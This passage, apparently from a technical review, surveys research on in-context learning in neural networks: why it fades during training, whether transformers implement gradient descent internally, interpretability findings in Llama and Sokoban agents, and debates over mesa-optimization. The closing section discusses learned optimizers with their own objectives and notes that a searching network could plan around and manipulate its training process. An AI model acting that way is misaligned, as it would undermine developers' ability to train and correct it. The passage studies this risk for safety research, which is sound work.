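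Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, continued some runs to 50 million. The ability to learn new labels from context rose to a peak and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even though every training sequence was bursty, so the network could always have found the answer in the context. They varied the data and the network to see what made a difference:

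| Change | Effect on learning from context |
|---|---|
| More characters | Stronger, and faded more slowly |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Stronger, but faded faster |
| Zipf's law with $\alpha = 1$ | Peaked much later and faded slowly |
| Zipf's law with $\alpha = 2$ | Never appeared |
| Wider network | Stronger, and faded more slowly |
| Deeper network | No consistent effect |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | Did not fade during the runs |

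The same fading occurred when they replaced the images with the numerical codes that the LLaMA language models use for words and parts of words. The fading was not visible in the training loss. They did not test whole language models, but they suggest that the large vocabulary and uneven word frequencies of natural language may delay it there.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the fading as a trade-off between fit and complexity. A memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. If $N$ is the amount of training and $D$ the number of tasks, the log odds in favor of memorizing are, in slightly simplified notation,

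$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - C(D).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and $C$ is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how fast the network learns (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with Zipf's law). Early in training, $N$ is small and the simpler, general solution wins. The first term then grows until memorizing takes over, at

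$$N^* = \left[\frac{C(D)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were one half, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the time until memorizing takes over. Adding tasks also tends to shrink $\Delta L$, because memorizing enough tasks gives nearly the same predictions as the general method. The time therefore grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, a classification problem and a game of predicting balls drawn from urns. After they fitted three constants in each setting, the formula's odds correlated at 0.98 or better with how close the transformers were to memorizing. This strongly supports the formula, but they chose settings in which two predictors explain nearly all of the behavior, and a real service could have many partial solutions available.

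The formula also led to a disagreement about what happens with very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues had found that above their threshold number of tasks, training only brings a transformer closer to the general solution. In the urn game, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even at high task counts, though they allow that memorizing might not take over within any possible training run. Gibson and colleagues propose that there is also an upper limit, set by how many chains the network can store. With somewhat more than 94 chains, their transformers found the general method and later lost it. They suggest that above the upper limit, the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve individual chains, so it keeps the general method. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes a similar sequence for artificial documents built from a set of topics.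 Above a certain number of topics, the in-context solution appears first and is later replaced by a specialized one, with the replacement coming later when there are more topics.

If developers train a network once and then freeze it, it may not matter whether the general method lasts forever or only for a very long time. It matters more if they keep training the network for years on data from the same customers.

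### Competition and cooperation

The ability that replaces in-context learning can still depend on the context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. Afterward, the transformer had memorized which label belonged to each character, but it could give that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the context. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, the transformer mostly followed the swapped labels early in training but always gave the memorized labels by the end.

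Only a test with contradictory or entirely new labels shows that this transformer no longer learns from context. If an evaluator instead removed the context, the transformer's accuracy would collapse, which might look like proof that it still learns from context.

In-context learning and memorizing also share parts of the network, so progress on one can help the other. Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work. The transformer then learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it a second layer from a network that had finished training on fixed labels. In the original setup, slow progress toward memorizing seems to have helped in-context learning appear, before memorizing displaced it.

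Their analysis predicts that in-context learning will last if it develops faster than the alternative and ends up just as accurate. In the original data it was at a disadvantage, because the network had to match two different drawings of the same character. When the researchers put an exact copy of the final image in the context, in-context learning persisted in both the small transformer and a 12-layer one.

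### Training while meanings change

Reshuffling labels in every sequence is an extreme way to change the tasks during outer training. A less extreme way is to keep the labels' meanings fixed for a while and then change them.

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) first tested whether real language models can use context to interpret unfamiliar words. A model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers took sentences like "The dog is happy" and replaced the embeddings of the noun and the adjective with random numbers. A reader could still identify the noun and the adjective from the word order, as with made-up words. The researchers then checked whether a simple classifier could do the same from the activations of MultiBERTs, a set of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Accuracy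 rose early in training but fell to chance by the end. A larger model, Pythia-1.4B, showed the same pattern. The use of context for ordinary words declined much more slowly.

Anand and colleagues trained models on a small artificial language and reset all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 training steps, a technique other researchers had developed to help models learn new languages. The models were nearly perfect on unseen tokens, whether the words in the language appeared equally often or at very different frequencies. They also stopped relying on recall, even for common words.

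Resets have this effect because each one makes what the network has memorized useless. If a network needs 600 steps to memorize what the tokens mean, and a reset comes every 1,000 steps, recall works only 40% of the time. A rule for working out a token's role from the rest of the sentence still works after a reset, so improvements to that rule accumulate. The rule's advantage over memorizing grows as resets become more frequent.

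Resetting the embeddings prevents them from holding useful knowledge, so Anand and colleagues stopped the resets partway through training. The models then memorized common words but still used context for rare and unseen ones, even when word frequencies were very uneven. A penalty on large weights, which had prevented fading in the 2023 experiments, did not preserve the ability to handle unseen tokens. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, while replacing about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings at each step. It became much better at simple logic problems that contained an unseen token, though they call this only a proof of concept.

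Too much change can stall training. Kirsch and colleagues' transformers barely improved for long periods, in one case about 35,000 steps, before the loss suddenly dropped. More tasks made these plateaus longer, and some runs with very many tasks were still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. Keeping the labels in a fixed order for part of each training batch removed the plateau. The transformer first memorized the fixed part, then learned the general method. Together with the slow learning on reshuffled labels, this suggests that a mixture of stable and changing patterns, which is common in real data, may produce an in-context learner more readily than constant change.

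### Narrow purposes and hidden tasks

All these networks had narrow jobs, such as predicting a number or labeling a character, but the job did not determine whether they memorized or learned. Raventós and colleagues' transformer always did the same kind of regression, yet it memorized when its training inputs came from 64 hidden tasks and learned when they came from 32,768.

A service with one official purpose can likewise involve many hidden tasks. A demand forecaster may serve thousands of shops, each with its own customers, promotions and seasons. If nothing in the input identifies which pattern applies, and each pattern has only a modest number of records, these experiments suggest that training will favor an in-context learner. A forecaster trained on years of data from just 20 large customers is more likely to recognize each customer and recall what it usually buys. Its developers might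 not notice the difference until they add a new customer.

The thresholds do not transfer to real data. Even in these artificial settings, they ranged from dozens of tasks to tens of thousands and varied with the network's size, the amount of data per task and the relative speed of learning. The researchers mostly drew their tasks independently from a simple distribution and used them equally often, whereas real tasks overlap and some are far more common than others. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks. Testing on real data is also difficult because, as *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes, it is often hard to tell how much the test data overlap with the training data.

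The direction of some effects is better established. More distinct tasks, fewer examples of each, and meanings that change during training all favored learning over recall in several settings. For network size, even the direction is uncertain. Kirsch and colleagues needed a large transformer to get general learning. In the 2023 fading experiments, wider networks kept the ability longer. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more, and Raventós and colleagues found that making their smaller transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold.

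Developers therefore cannot determine from the number of training tasks or weights whether a network can learn new tasks without changing its weights. They can test this by freezing the weights and giving the network invented tasks whose rules contradict those in its training data. They would need to repeat the test after any further training, because the network can lose this ability even as its training loss improves.

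## What inspection of the networks shows

Tests with invented tasks can show that a frozen network learns new rules, but not how it does so, because very different procedures can produce nearly the same choices. Some researchers have therefore examined the network's activations and weights. The simplest approach is to decode a quantity, such as a running count of wins, from the activations. Success shows that the information is there, but the network may never use it. Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations that carry the quantity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a general shift in research on transformers from observing correlations to intervening. The shift has been slower in research on in-context learners, where only a few studies intervene.

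### Comparing a network's memory with a Bayesian one

Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs that nearly matched the behavior of Bayes-optimal agents, then checked whether the networks also worked like those agents internally. They used ten prediction tasks, such as predicting the flips of a biased coin, and four two-armed bandit tasks. Each task lasted 20 steps and had a Bayes-optimal solution they could calculate.

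An LSTM with fixed weights and a Bayesian solution are both state machines. The current state $s$ and the new input $x$ determine the output $y$ and the next state:

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1}).$$

For a coin, the Bayesian machine's state is a pair of counts, one for heads and one for tails, while the LSTM's state is 64 numbers with no obvious meaning. To compare them, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some map $\phi$ from $N$'s states to $M$'s states preserves both transitions and outputs. Whenever an input takes $N$ from $s$ to $s'$, the same input takes $M$ from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(s')$, and $M$'s output in state $\phi(s)$ equals $N$'s output in state $s$. If each machine simulates the other, they perform the same computation but represent their states differently.

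A trained network will not meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers trained a small separate network as $\phi$ and measured two kinds of error. State dissimilarity is the average squared distance between the translated states and the states $M$ reaches on the same inputs. Output dissimilarity is the difference between $N$'s outputs and the outputs $M$ gives from the translated states.

State dissimilarity was low on almost every task, but often no lower than for networks with random, untrained weights. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after each input history, so $\phi$ can compute the counts from the state. Untrained networks also showed another apparent sign of structure, the concentration of variation in the state along a few directions. The two to four main directions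 accounted for 88% to 97% of the variation in trained networks and 93% to 98% in untrained ones.

Output dissimilarity is a better test because an untrained network may preserve the history without turning it into good predictions. When the researchers translated the trained LSTMs' states into Bayesian states, the outputs agreed almost perfectly. When they did the reverse, putting a translated Bayesian state into the LSTM's memory and computing the LSTM's output, the differences were not negligible. This reverse test is the part of the study closest to an intervention, since it replaces the contents of the network's memory.

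They attribute the error to the LSTMs storing more information than the task requires. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they leave the Bayesian machine in the same state, but they may leave an LSTM in two different states. In that case, no translation can map the Bayesian machine's single state to both. The implant may also have contributed to the error, because it set only the main components of the memory and left the rest at their average values, a combination the network may never reach by itself. The evidence therefore supports a close structural match, but not an identical computation.

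Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the activations of such agents serve as belief states, which are probabilities over the tasks the agent might face. They tested this by comparing an agent that kept its memory between episodes with one that lost its memory after each episode but received the task's identity from the second episode on. They reasoned that if both did equally well, the first agent must be carrying a belief about the task from one episode to the next.

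Both agents behaved alike. In a bandit where one arm always gave a point and the other never did, they guessed once and then always chose correctly, averaging 9.5 points in 10 pulls. In a corridor with a goal at one end, they searched on the first visit and went straight to the goal on the second.

Each environment had only two tasks, however, so the agent with memory needed to carry over one bit. Any agent that solved the problem would have matched the informed one, whether its memory held a probability, the location of the goal or a rule such as "repeat what worked". The comparison shows that knowledge of the task is enough to explain the performance, but it doesn't show what form that knowledge takes. Alver and Precup did not decode or change any activations.

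### A gradient step in an attention layer

A network could also adapt by fitting a small model to its recent inputs, much as ordinary training fits a large one. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for this in transformers trained to predict the next observation in a sequence. In their simplest sequences, each observation $s_t$ was a list of numbers, and the next was $W^* s_t$ plus noise. The researchers drew a new random matrix $W^*$ for every sequence, so a network could not do well by memorizing a single matrix.

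A good predictor has to estimate $W^*$ from the sequence so far. If $\Phi$ is the estimate, its total error on the transitions already seen is

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2.$$

Starting from some estimate $\Phi_0$, one step of gradient descent on this error, with step size $\eta$, gives

$$\Phi_1 = \Phi_0 + \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} (s_{t'+1} - \Phi_0 s_{t'})\, s_{t'}^\top.$$

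The improved prediction for the next observation is then

$$\Phi_1 s_t = \Phi_0 s_t + \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \underbrace{(s_{t'+1} - \Phi_0 s_{t'})}_{\text{value}}\; \underbrace{(s_{t'}^\top s_t)}_{\text{key} \,\cdot\, \text{query}}.$$

This sum has the form of an attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Such a layer compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, then adds up "values" from those positions, giving more weight to better matches. Here the query is the current observation, the key is an earlier observation, and the value is the error that $\Phi_0$ made in predicting what came after that earlier observation. A linear attention layer, which uses the product of key and query directly as the weight, can therefore output exactly what the model would predict after one gradient step, without computing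 $\Phi_1$ explicitly. This requires each position to hold both an observation and the one before it.

Suppose the sequence is 4, 2, 1, in which each number is half the previous one, and start from $\Phi_0 = 0$ with $\eta = 0.04$. The initial errors are 2 after the 4 and 1 after the 2. The layer predicts 0.04 × (2 × 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 1) = 0.4, and the right answer is 0.5. A second gradient step would bring the prediction to 0.48.

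Von Oswald and colleagues found a construction for networks with several layers that works better than repeating this step. Earlier layers rescale the current observation according to how much the past observations vary in each direction. A single gradient step on the rescaled problem then comes close to the least-squares solution, which minimizes the error. In the example, the right rescaling is equivalent to a step size of 1/(4² + 2²) = 0.05, and one step gives exactly 0.5.

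### How trained transformers compare with the construction

The clearest result comes from a single layer of linear attention that von Oswald and colleagues trained only to predict the next observation, using the paired observations that the construction requires. After training, its weights almost exactly matched the predicted pattern, and its loss converged to that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting estimate. In a layer this simple, the weights fully determine the computation, so the match in weights is much stronger evidence than a match in behavior.

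A network with six such layers also developed very regular weights. A formula with 16 numbers per attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) could replace the usual 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy. The formula was hard to interpret, so the researchers used linear probes, which try to predict a chosen quantity from a weighted sum of the activations. The probes could decode both the next observation and the rescaled current one, and decoding improved with depth and sequence length, as the construction predicts.

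The researchers found similar patterns in standard transformers that received one observation at a time. The first layer learned to copy the previous observation alongside the current one, which produces the pairs the later layers need. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing a later attention layer with a linear one trained to copy its outputs barely affected the loss. Transformers with three and seven layers improved over a sequence almost exactly as the multi-layer algorithm did with three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not for resemblance to the transformers, so fitting alone does not explain the match.

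These findings are weaker evidence for a specific algorithm than the single-layer result. The next observation should become easier to decode from layer to layer in any network that refines its prediction gradually. The rescaled observation is more specific to this algorithm, but the probes do not show that later layers use it. Replacing an attention layer is an intervention, but it tests whether that layer's operation is roughly linear, not whether the network relies on the decoded quantity.

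A characteristic mistake provides further evidence. After training, von Oswald and colleagues gave the transformers regression problems as alternating inputs and answers, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The transformers improved with more examples but did worse than they could have. The copying layer pairs every two neighbors, so it also treats $x_2$ as the answer to $y_1$, although the two are unrelated. Least squares on the same overlapping pairs gave a similar error curve, including a brief early rise. Adding a specially trained separator after each pair considerably improved the transformers' performance.

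The transformers could also learn a second regression problem placed directly after the first. But $L_t$ gives old transitions the same weight as new ones, so a network that minimized it exactly would recover slowly from a change, like the learner that assumes a fixed coin.

The researchers call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, though whether it fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition is a separate dispute. They also say more research is needed outside their controlled setting.

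### Whether real language models learn this way

The gradient-descent account began with transformers trained directly on regression problems. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports that these transformers still behaved much like gradient descent on inputs and scales they had not seen in training, although the match was worse in deeper networks.

Later tests of deeper networks found larger differences. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) describes a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. It generalized poorly when the right-hand sides of the equations came from an unfamiliar distribution. Gradient descent should be robust to this change, because its convergence speed depends on the equations' coefficients, which kept the same properties. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent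 In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a "cliff-shaped" collapse, in which predictions were nearly perfect on familiar data but failed abruptly after a moderate shift. Least squares either stays exact under such shifts or gets worse gradually. These results are evidence against a general-purpose algorithm inside the network, but the network could still contain a good approximation that works only within the range of the training data.

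Researchers also disagree about which algorithm within that range fits best. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope and so needs fewer steps. This account is closer to von Oswald and colleagues' than it sounds, because for squared error, the rescaling in their multi-layer construction uses the same information about curvature.

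Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, raise a broader objection. Showing that some set of weights can carry out gradient descent does not show that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Much of the earlier evidence came from networks trained on nothing but sequences of worked examples from one narrow family of problems. Shen and colleagues make three further arguments about real models:

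- **Weights.** The hand-built construction for regression would require more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices to be zero. The actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero.
- **Order.** Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers change when the examples in its prompt change places. The researchers measured this in LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight examples.
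- **Effects.** Putting examples in the prompt and training on them by gradient descent changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities in different ways. How the two methods compared also varied with the data set and the number of examples.

The argument from zeros is the weakest, because a network could carry out the same computation in a rotated coordinate system, where few entries would be near zero. Sensitivity to order rules out exact batch gradient descent, as it ruled out exact Bayesian sampling in Chen and colleagues' bandit transformers, but the network could still be approximating gradient descent. The comparison of effects is evidence mainly against the idea that a prompt acts like fine-tuning the language model itself or a large part of it. Von Oswald and colleagues instead proposed a small temporary model represented in the activations, which fine-tuning LLaMA does not test for.

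Their work also answers part of the objection about training, since their transformers learned only to predict the next observation. But the sequences all came from one family of artificial systems and were very unlike ordinary text.

Another defense says that context acts like a change of weights, whatever algorithm the network uses. *Learning without training* (2025) derives this for a block made of an attention layer followed by a feedforward network. Suppose the attention layer outputs the vector $a$ without the context and $a + \delta$ with it, and $W$ is the next weight matrix. Leaving aside the connections that bypass layers,

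$$W(a + \delta) = \left(W + \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}\right)a.$$

The left side is what the network computes with the context, and the right side is what it would compute without the context but with altered weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any block and any position in more realistic transformers. The equation is exact, but it would hold for random weights too, so it doesn't show which learning algorithm, if any, training has produced. *Learning without training* makes clear that the network never computes the altered weights.

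In 2026, it was still an open question whether trained networks perform gradient descent internally. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, calls the idea that each layer performs one gradient step a "still-debated hypothesis". *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) says it is unclear from experiments whether training produces gradient descent.

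### Signals of surprise in a language model

A network that learns from rewards might plausibly do so by tracking how much each action is worth. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) proved that one linear attention block can perform the updates of two standard algorithms of this kind, SARSA and actor-critic. When they trained such blocks, the weights took on the predicted structure. But they trained the blocks to reproduce the algorithm's own updates and included the current value estimates in the input. The result therefore shows that a transformer can run these algorithms, but doesn't show that it would discover them from rewards or text.

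Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such an algorithm in Llama 3 70B, which Meta had trained on text. They searched for the temporal-difference error, the signal that drives many reinforcement learning algorithms:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward the learner expects from action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward it receives, $s'$ is the situation it reaches, and $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to later rewards. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected. When $\gamma = 0$, the error is the error term in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

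In the main experiment, Llama chose left or right twice per episode, and only the second choice brought a reward. It played 100 games of 30 episodes, with the first seven episodes random, and often found the best route. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter version performed at about chance. A model that learns from temporal-difference errors described the larger version's choices better than one based only on immediate rewards.

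The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a larger set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. The feature that best matched the temporal-difference error was in block 34 of 80 and had a correlation of 0.58 with it. Its activation jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward or arrived somewhere unexpected, including in games whose rules changed halfway through.

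A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers had searched many features to find it. Their interventions provide more important evidence. Zeroing this feature made Llama play significantly worse and less like the temporal-difference learner. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block did not make Llama's choices less like the learner's. Forcing the original feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the traces of expected rewards and errors in later activations.

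They repeated the test with records of a learning agent finding its way through a 5 × 5 grid. Llama predicted the agent's actions better when the records showed the true rewards than when they showed random ones. Switching off four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75, significantly reduced its accuracy, but switching off the least correlated features in the same blocks had very little effect.

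Demircan and colleagues have good evidence that Llama uses these features, but weaker evidence that the features represent temporal-difference errors in particular. A general signal of surprise would also jump at unexpected rewards, and the researchers found similar signals when Llama was predicting a random walk with no rewards. They interpret those signals as temporal-difference learning about which states follow which. The control features may also have been poor comparisons, since a feature with almost no correlation with the error might have been inactive for most of the task. Equally active features unrelated to surprise would have made a stricter control.

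Removing part of a network can cause damage largely unrelated to that part's normal role, so Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) combined removal with replacement in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave a small language model, Pythia-410M, prompts that contained 50 copies of one symbol and 150 of another, or the reverse, and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. They then looked for small groups of attention heads where setting the outputs to zero would remove the shift and replacing them with averages from the opposite prompts would reproduce it.

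Replacement alone is not enough either, because it can change the answer even when other heads would preserve the effect if the selected ones were removed. Removing groups of one to 12 heads eliminated between 66% and 92% of the shift, depending on the order of the symbols. Eight heads chosen with artificial yes-or-no prompts also mattered for ordinary language. When the model judged which of two states had more reports supporting it, removing those heads lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random groups. But heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols sometimes failed the replacement test on another. The heads respond to evidence, but not simply to its total count, which is all a Bayesian coin predictor would need.

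### Plans in a game-playing network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from rewards, without any built-in method for planning. They trained linear probes to predict from the network's activations whether the agent would later step onto each square or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

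The researchers then changed the agent's plans in 400 specially designed levels. In 200 of them, the agent could take a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. In the other 200, it had the same choice for pushing a box. The researchers added the probes' directions to the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

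| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes also worked sometimes, so the success rates would be hard to interpret without this control. The difference shows that the agent acts on the plans the probes decode.

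In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained how a similar network builds its plans. They found that 59 of its 96 memory channels, each a grid of activations matching the board, mark the squares where the agent or a box will move in a given direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the share solved by 41.3%.

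The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route emerge. The researchers used this account to alter the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it could solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks trained from different random starts.

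Sokoban's rules never change, so these networks plan within a level instead of learning a new task. They are also unusually easy to inspect, because their activations line up with the squares of the board. Bandit learners have no such layout, but researchers know exactly what the memory should contain. They could raise only the count of wins for one arm in an LSTM's memory and check whether the network's next choices shift as much as a Bayesian player's would.

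## Whether a learned learner is an optimizer with its own goal

The Sokoban network plans without ever learning new rules, while a bandit network learns which arm gives more reward, possibly without planning. Arguments about the dangers of in-context learners often conflate learning, planning and having a goal. A 2020 dispute helped to separate them. It began with an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, who co-wrote the 2018 prefrontal cortex paper.

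Botvinick recalled that his group had trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks and was surprised to find that the networks' activity had become a learning algorithm. In notes on the interview and the 2018 paper, Adam Scholl listed three conditions that the group considered sufficient for this: the system has a memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and the training data are a sequence of similar inputs. Botvinick thought the effect was unavoidable under these conditions. Scholl considered it a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization and tentative evidence that training tends strongly toward it.

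The experiments support a weaker claim. Even with the best settings, most of Wang and colleagues' networks did not fully master the photograph task, and networks trained on few tasks often just memorize them. The list also leaves out an input that shows how earlier choices turned out. Without it, the bandit network performed at chance. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary, since Genewein and colleagues' networks learned in context after training only to predict the next symbol.

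### Learning without search

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the networks do learn, but that this shouldn't change anyone's mind about mesa-optimization. The basic theory of partially observable problems already implies that a good bandit policy depends on the history, and reinforcement learning usually finds good policies. Shah compared the network to an agent that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is.

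Shah pointed out that people can mean two things when they call mesa-optimization likely. One is that a trained agent will adapt without changes to its weights, which is close to certain for any capable agent. The other is that the weights will encode a search algorithm. Shah considered the bandit results almost no evidence for the second claim, because they concern behavior, and a policy can behave well without searching. Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed that the results were neither new nor evidence about the networks' internal structure.

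A simple count supports Shah's point. In a bandit with two arms and 100 pulls, the player can face about 4.4 million combinations of past wins and losses. A table could list the best arm for each one. Computing the table would require a search through possible futures, working backward from the last pull, but a player that only looked up the answers would not be searching. Outer training could likewise do the difficult computation in advance and leave a network that turns counts into choices.

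Scholl answered that Wang and colleagues' network had behaved like a planner in the two-step task, though Wang and colleagues doubted that it was planning. Scholl also found it hard to see how Duan and colleagues' network could find targets in mazes so quickly without searching for them in some sense. Shah replied that this broader sense of "search" would make every generally intelligent agent a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could make the idea more or less likely.

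Another participant, Nevan Wichers, suggested that the network might follow a simple rule, such as usually choosing the picture that had given the most reward in the last few rounds. The reply was that these networks approximate Bayesian inference by tracking sufficient statistics, which summarize all the information the history contains about the task. This reply is convincing for ordinary bandits. Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, and a player repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. However long the game lasts, the player spends two pulls in nine on the worse arm and loses about 11 points per 100 pulls. Wang and colleagues' network did better than Thompson sampling, which pulls the worse arm less and less often. In the photograph task, however, staying with the winner is the best strategy, because a single reward is enough to identify the right picture.

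Knowing that a network tracks sufficient statistics doesn't show whether it searches, either. The lookup table for the bandit needs the same counts of wins and losses as a planner. Mikulik and colleagues found evidence that trained LSTMs track such counts, which makes the simplest rules less likely but is compatible with both a planner and a table.

Some researchers use a broader definition of optimization. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, counts a recurrent agent as a learned optimizer if its activations run a reinforcement learning algorithm that adapts to each task. The bandit LSTM meets this definition, but calling it an optimizer then adds little to the observation that it learns.

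### When training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which an optimizer must run an internal search guided by an explicit objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but they don't count it as an optimizer because its designer did the searching. They call the objective used in training the base objective, and the objective inside a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, the mesa-objective. The behavioral objective is the one an observer would infer from a system's behavior, so even a system that runs no search, such as a bottle cap, has one.

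They also offered a simple model of when training would favor a network that optimizes as it runs. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a network that can contribute $x$ bits of its own on each task costs $f(x)$ of them. The total that goes into each task is then

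$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 10,000 bits and each bit of optimization at run time uses up 100 bits of training. With 10 kinds of task, a network that contributes nothing at run time gets a total of 1,000 bits per task, and one that contributes 10 bits gets 910. With 1,000 kinds of task, the totals are 10 and 19. Under these assumptions, optimizing at run time gives a higher total when there are more than 100 kinds of task.

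The prediction that varied tasks favor work at run time fits the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues, whose transformers learned new tasks only after training on many. But $x$ can stand for any procedure that narrows down the options during a task, including counting wins. The model is therefore a reason to expect adaptation, though expecting search requires a further argument.

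Hubinger and colleagues base that argument mainly on compression. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more information than describing a general method for finding a path. If training favors short descriptions, it may produce a path-finder even when it uses only one maze. A penalty on computing time would instead favor rules that training has worked out in advance. Memory helps search by giving the network more time to compute. Gradient descent must also reach the search algorithm through small improvements, which may be difficult if most of the algorithm has to be in place before it helps.

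Two of their suggestions concern system design. Building search into the software would make the network less likely to develop its own. Developers could also restrict each system to a narrow task, such as by building many separate AI services instead of one general agent. But a service with one official purpose can still face many hidden tasks, as the forecaster for thousands of shops does, and under this model that variety favors work at run time.

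### Search and control

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, first saw Botvinick's account as significant evidence for mesa-optimization, but after Shah's criticism saw it as only a small amount of evidence. Demski proposed distinguishing inner search from inner control. A searcher compares options, for example by using a model of the world to predict their results. A controller moves toward an outcome by responding directly to feedback, as a thermostat does. Search seems more worrying because a searcher with a good enough model could plan around its own training process and find ways to manipulate that process.

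Demski didn't think that control was therefore safe, since an inner reinforcement learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and behave in ways nobody anticipated. The boundary between control and search is also blurred. Another participant noted that simple linear estimates can approximate the answers calculus would give, and that a system made of control-like parts might approximate search equally well.

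On present evidence, the bandit LSTM is a controller. It pulls the eleventh arm first, which may not require planning because that arm had the same role in every episode. Training could have built in the response "start with the eleventh arm, then pull the one it indicates". No published inspection of such a network has found it comparing possible futures.

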